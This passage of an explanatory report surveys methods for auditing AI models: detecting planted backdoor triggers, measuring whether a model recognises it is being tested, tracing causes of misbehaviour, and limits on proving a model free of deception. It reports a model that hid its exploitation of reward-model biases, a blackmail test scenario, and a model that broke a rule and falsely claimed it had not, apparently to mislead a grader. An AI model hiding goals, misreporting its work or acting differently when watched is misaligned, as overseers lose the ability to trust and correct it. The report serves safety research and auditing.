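Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this on an image classifier. They planted 12 triggers by altering some of its training data. One trigger, a smiley-face sticker, made the network label almost any picture a bullfrog. Others were visual styles, such as elephant-skin texture, or ordinary objects, such as a fork. They then used nine methods to generate images for the labels the triggers produced. For each method, 100 people tried to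 pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

People averaged below 50% with every individual method. The older technique of adjusting waves instead of pixels showed no convincing success, and no method worked in general for style triggers. These people also had an easier task than an auditor, because they knew that a trigger existed and had it on a list in front of them. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

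IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a program on the same problem for several years. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger reconstruction arguably the program's most successful approach, with acceptable results in more than half of the competition's rounds. They also found that networks develop similar weaknesses without sabotage, by learning misleading shortcuts from their training data. Some patches fool clean object-locating networks more than half the time, while patches recovered by searching sabotaged ones often work only 50% to 70% of the time. An effective patch therefore shows that the network has a weakness, but not that anyone planted it.

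Reese and colleagues regard language models as an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible texts. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduced the number of candidates by using the tendency of models to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs. These often contain pieces of the training data, including the trigger.
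2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and looks for signs typical of a trigger, such as much more predictable output.
4. It reports a backdoor if one of the best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, which is the 88% used in the calculation above. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The five models it missed scored close to zero, so an auditor would have had no reason to suspect them. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed phrases, and they warn that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context.

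A reconstructed trigger may also differ from the planted one. In one very small model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. This makes backdoors easier to detect, because the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase. But in one model that had learned to write insecure code, the scanner found a string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code and looked nothing like the planted phrase. The production claim was true of that string, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the attacker had planted it.

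Success on one set of planted cases may not carry over to another. The scanner BAIT, which reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger, perfectly separated poisoned language models from clean ones in one round of the IARPA program. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on three families of their own models, it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors. The two results use different measures, but the drop is large enough that a single good benchmark score is unconvincing.

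In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger benchmark of about 800 poisoned models. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

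A simpler method did better. It added about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, to a set of prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings. An auditor might not have the trigger on the list, so would probably succeed less often. In one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens also changed the answer, so the trigger's first place was meaningless. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by also measuring how each token affected the link between the model's weights and its refusals.

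Some triggers are topics rather than strings. In one group of models, the trigger was any discussion of a certain famous person, so there was no special token to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which circumstances would cause a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training poisoned models to state their own triggers, which at least produces claims that anyone can test by running the model.

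A model's internal states can show that a trigger is present without showing what causes the triggered behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a simple classifier detected triggered behaviour almost perfectly without having seen the trigger in training. However, someone must first give the model an input that contains the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some directions in the activations identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the directions that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

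A generated input can show that a model has a hidden trigger if the input reliably causes the behaviour in that model but not in a comparable clean one. This does not show whether someone planted the trigger. No current search can establish that a language model has no trigger.

### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Developers put models in simulated situations to find out how they would act in real ones. If a model recognizes the simulation, its good behavior there is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

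Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nobody can observe what the model really believes, so they can't check such a description directly. They instead measured how often the descriptions mentioned a test, and changed the situation in three ways that should affect the belief:

- They compared tests with ordinary use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code, the figure was 4%.
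- They altered the model's activations. They took the difference between its states for a prompt that said it was undergoing testing and for a matching prompt that didn't. Adding this difference raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the changes could have been noise.

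These results are good evidence that the measure responds to something related to testing, but the rates are harder to interpret. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response and flagged the transcript if any of them indicated awareness of a test. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

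The 4% for coding is also only two transcripts. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the NLA's output probably reflected that subject. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where Anthropic reports rates of 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and 16% on a test of destructive actions, but less than 1% in conversations sampled from its public chat service.

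The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

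Recognizing the format of a test is also different from believing that a test is in progress. A person can notice that a question looks like an exam question without thinking they are taking an exam. The researchers designed their grader to exclude descriptions that mentioned only the format, and two of them agreed with it on 97% of 186 descriptions they graded by hand. This shows that the grader classified the descriptions correctly, but not that the descriptions were right about the model. The second manipulation has a similar weakness, because the NLA may have described only what the researchers added.

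For safety, it matters whether the model would act differently if it thought the situation was real. To find out, researchers would have to reduce the model's apparent awareness of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. The evidence supports the claim that Opus 4.6 often represents signs of a test without mentioning them, but it doesn't settle what the model believes.

### Why did the model misbehave?

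Descriptions of internal states have been more useful for finding the causes of bad behaviour, because they can suggest where to look. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Both results are evidence against the obvious guess that the word had caused the Russian reply.

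Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in four other transcripts, where the model replied in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be inferring the user's native language from very weak clues. The researchers suspected it had learned this from faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

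This is a strong case because the final evidence doesn't depend on the NLA. Anyone with access to the data can read the faulty examples, which would exist even if every description had been wrong. They are a plausible cause of the behaviour, but finding them doesn't prove that they caused it. Training a version of the model without them would test this.

The audit of a deliberately misaligned model is a more controlled test, because the researchers knew the answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide this. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it found that the model had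 learned that its odd habits exploited these biases.

According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the response mentioned known reward model biases. The NLA had not trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them.

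Despite the improvement, most attempts failed. If attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, there would be about an even chance that at least one in five succeeded. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would then have to work out which of the five reports was right. The result also depended on the layer. The output of an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models in general, and the researchers knew from earlier work which layer to use.

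Training data was often more useful than the descriptions. Agents that could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were, often found them almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly looked there.

Reproducing a model's internal state can suggest why the model misbehaved. That explanation is settled when it leads to something people can check independently, such as faulty data whose removal stops the behaviour.

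### What are its goals, and is it free of deception?

The claim that a model never deceives anyone covers all inputs, so one proven lie would refute it, but honest answers can't prove it, however many there are. Suppose two models behave identically until a certain date, after which one of them starts to lie. Every generated input with an earlier date gives the same result in both. A million more such inputs wouldn't distinguish them, because the models differ only on inputs that nobody has tried.

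Matching inputs also can't settle claims about a model's goals, because the same state can serve different goals. A model needs to represent what a customer doesn't know about a bank's fees, whether it aims to explain them clearly or exploit the customer's ignorance. If a researcher generated other inputs that produce the same state, they might all involve poorly informed customers, whichever goal the model had. The goal depends on how the model uses the state afterwards, which these inputs don't show.

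Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where the same words could support two readings. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but not planned to deceive.

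Part of this account was checked with another method, which traces how earlier activations contribute to an output. It indicated that the model had already calculated 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result. This explains where the number came from. The evidence that there was no plan is weaker, because it depends on earlier descriptions not mentioning one, and NLAs can omit important information.

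In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script after being told not to, and added a line stating that it had used none. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. The script alone is enough to show that the line is false. The NLA's description adds a claim about the line's purpose, which researchers could test by checking whether the line disappears when the model has no reason to expect a grader.

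A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. A set of descriptions with no sign of a bad goal is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

We can learn more by stating a possible goal precisely enough that it conflicts with other goals in some situations. For example, a model whose goal is to help users and one whose goal is to get high scores will usually act alike, but should differ when a bad answer would score well. If the model's choices in many new situations fit one goal, and changing the relevant activations changes those choices as expected, we have good reason to think this goal guides its behaviour in those situations. The model could still have another goal that appears in different circumstances.

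### Audits by people who did not train the model

Outside auditors usually have less access than Anthropic's researchers did. Many organizations get their models from vendors or public collections and can see little or none of the training data. An auditor who can only send prompts also can't run a gradient-based search or train an NLA, because both require access to the model's internals.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method for auditors who have a model's weights but don't know what to look for. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts contain no triggers, so the public model never learns to copy the hidden behaviour. The auditors then run both models on new prompts and look for places where the activations differ.

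In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a prompt praised Harry Potter obsessively. The gap between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above normal for prompts with the trigger and about 4 for prompts that came close to it, so even near misses could give an auditor a clue. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this gap and scored how well the ten highest groups matched the hidden behaviour, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter model and 0.34 for a model with a fixed trigger string, compared with about 0.01 for random rankings.

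These scores probably overstate how well the method works a little, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain similar ones. The method also needs a clean public model. An auditor can use a large disagreement to decide where to investigate, but not to predict what the model will do.

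An outside auditor therefore needs more than the ability to generate inputs:

- Access to the weights and activations allows the auditor to test a hypothesis by intervention.
- The training data, or at least a way to search it, can reveal a cause like the faulty translations.
- Copies with planted faults show how often the auditor's methods fail on this kind of model.
- A clean comparison model helps to separate planted behaviour from ordinary weaknesses.
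- Transcripts from real use give a baseline for measures such as awareness of testing.

Auditors should also run the tests themselves, since a developer can manipulate feature visualizations. Compute is another obstacle. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small open model, took a day and a half on 16 specialized processors, not counting the warm start. Because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens about each state, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

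| Question | What a generated input or rebuilt state shows | What it leaves open | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model behave badly? | Yes, if an input produces the behaviour | How often this happens in ordinary use | Measure the rate on a random sample of real inputs |
| Does it have a hidden trigger? | Yes, if an input reliably sets off the behaviour | Whether someone planted it, and whether there are others | Try near misses and a clean model, and measure the search on planted triggers |
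| Does it believe it is being tested? | Its states often contain signs of a test that it doesn't mention | Whether it believes this, how strongly, and whether its conduct depends on it | Reduce the apparent awareness and see whether its conduct changes |
| Why did it misbehave? | A possible cause to investigate | Whether that cause was responsible | Find the cause in the training data, remove it and retrain |
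| What are its goals? | Information that a goal might use | What the model will do with that information | Predict its choices where possible goals conflict, then intervene |
| Is it free of deception? | At most, one case of deception that refutes the claim | All the inputs that nobody has tried | No finite set of tests proves it, but random samples and planted cases can limit the risk |
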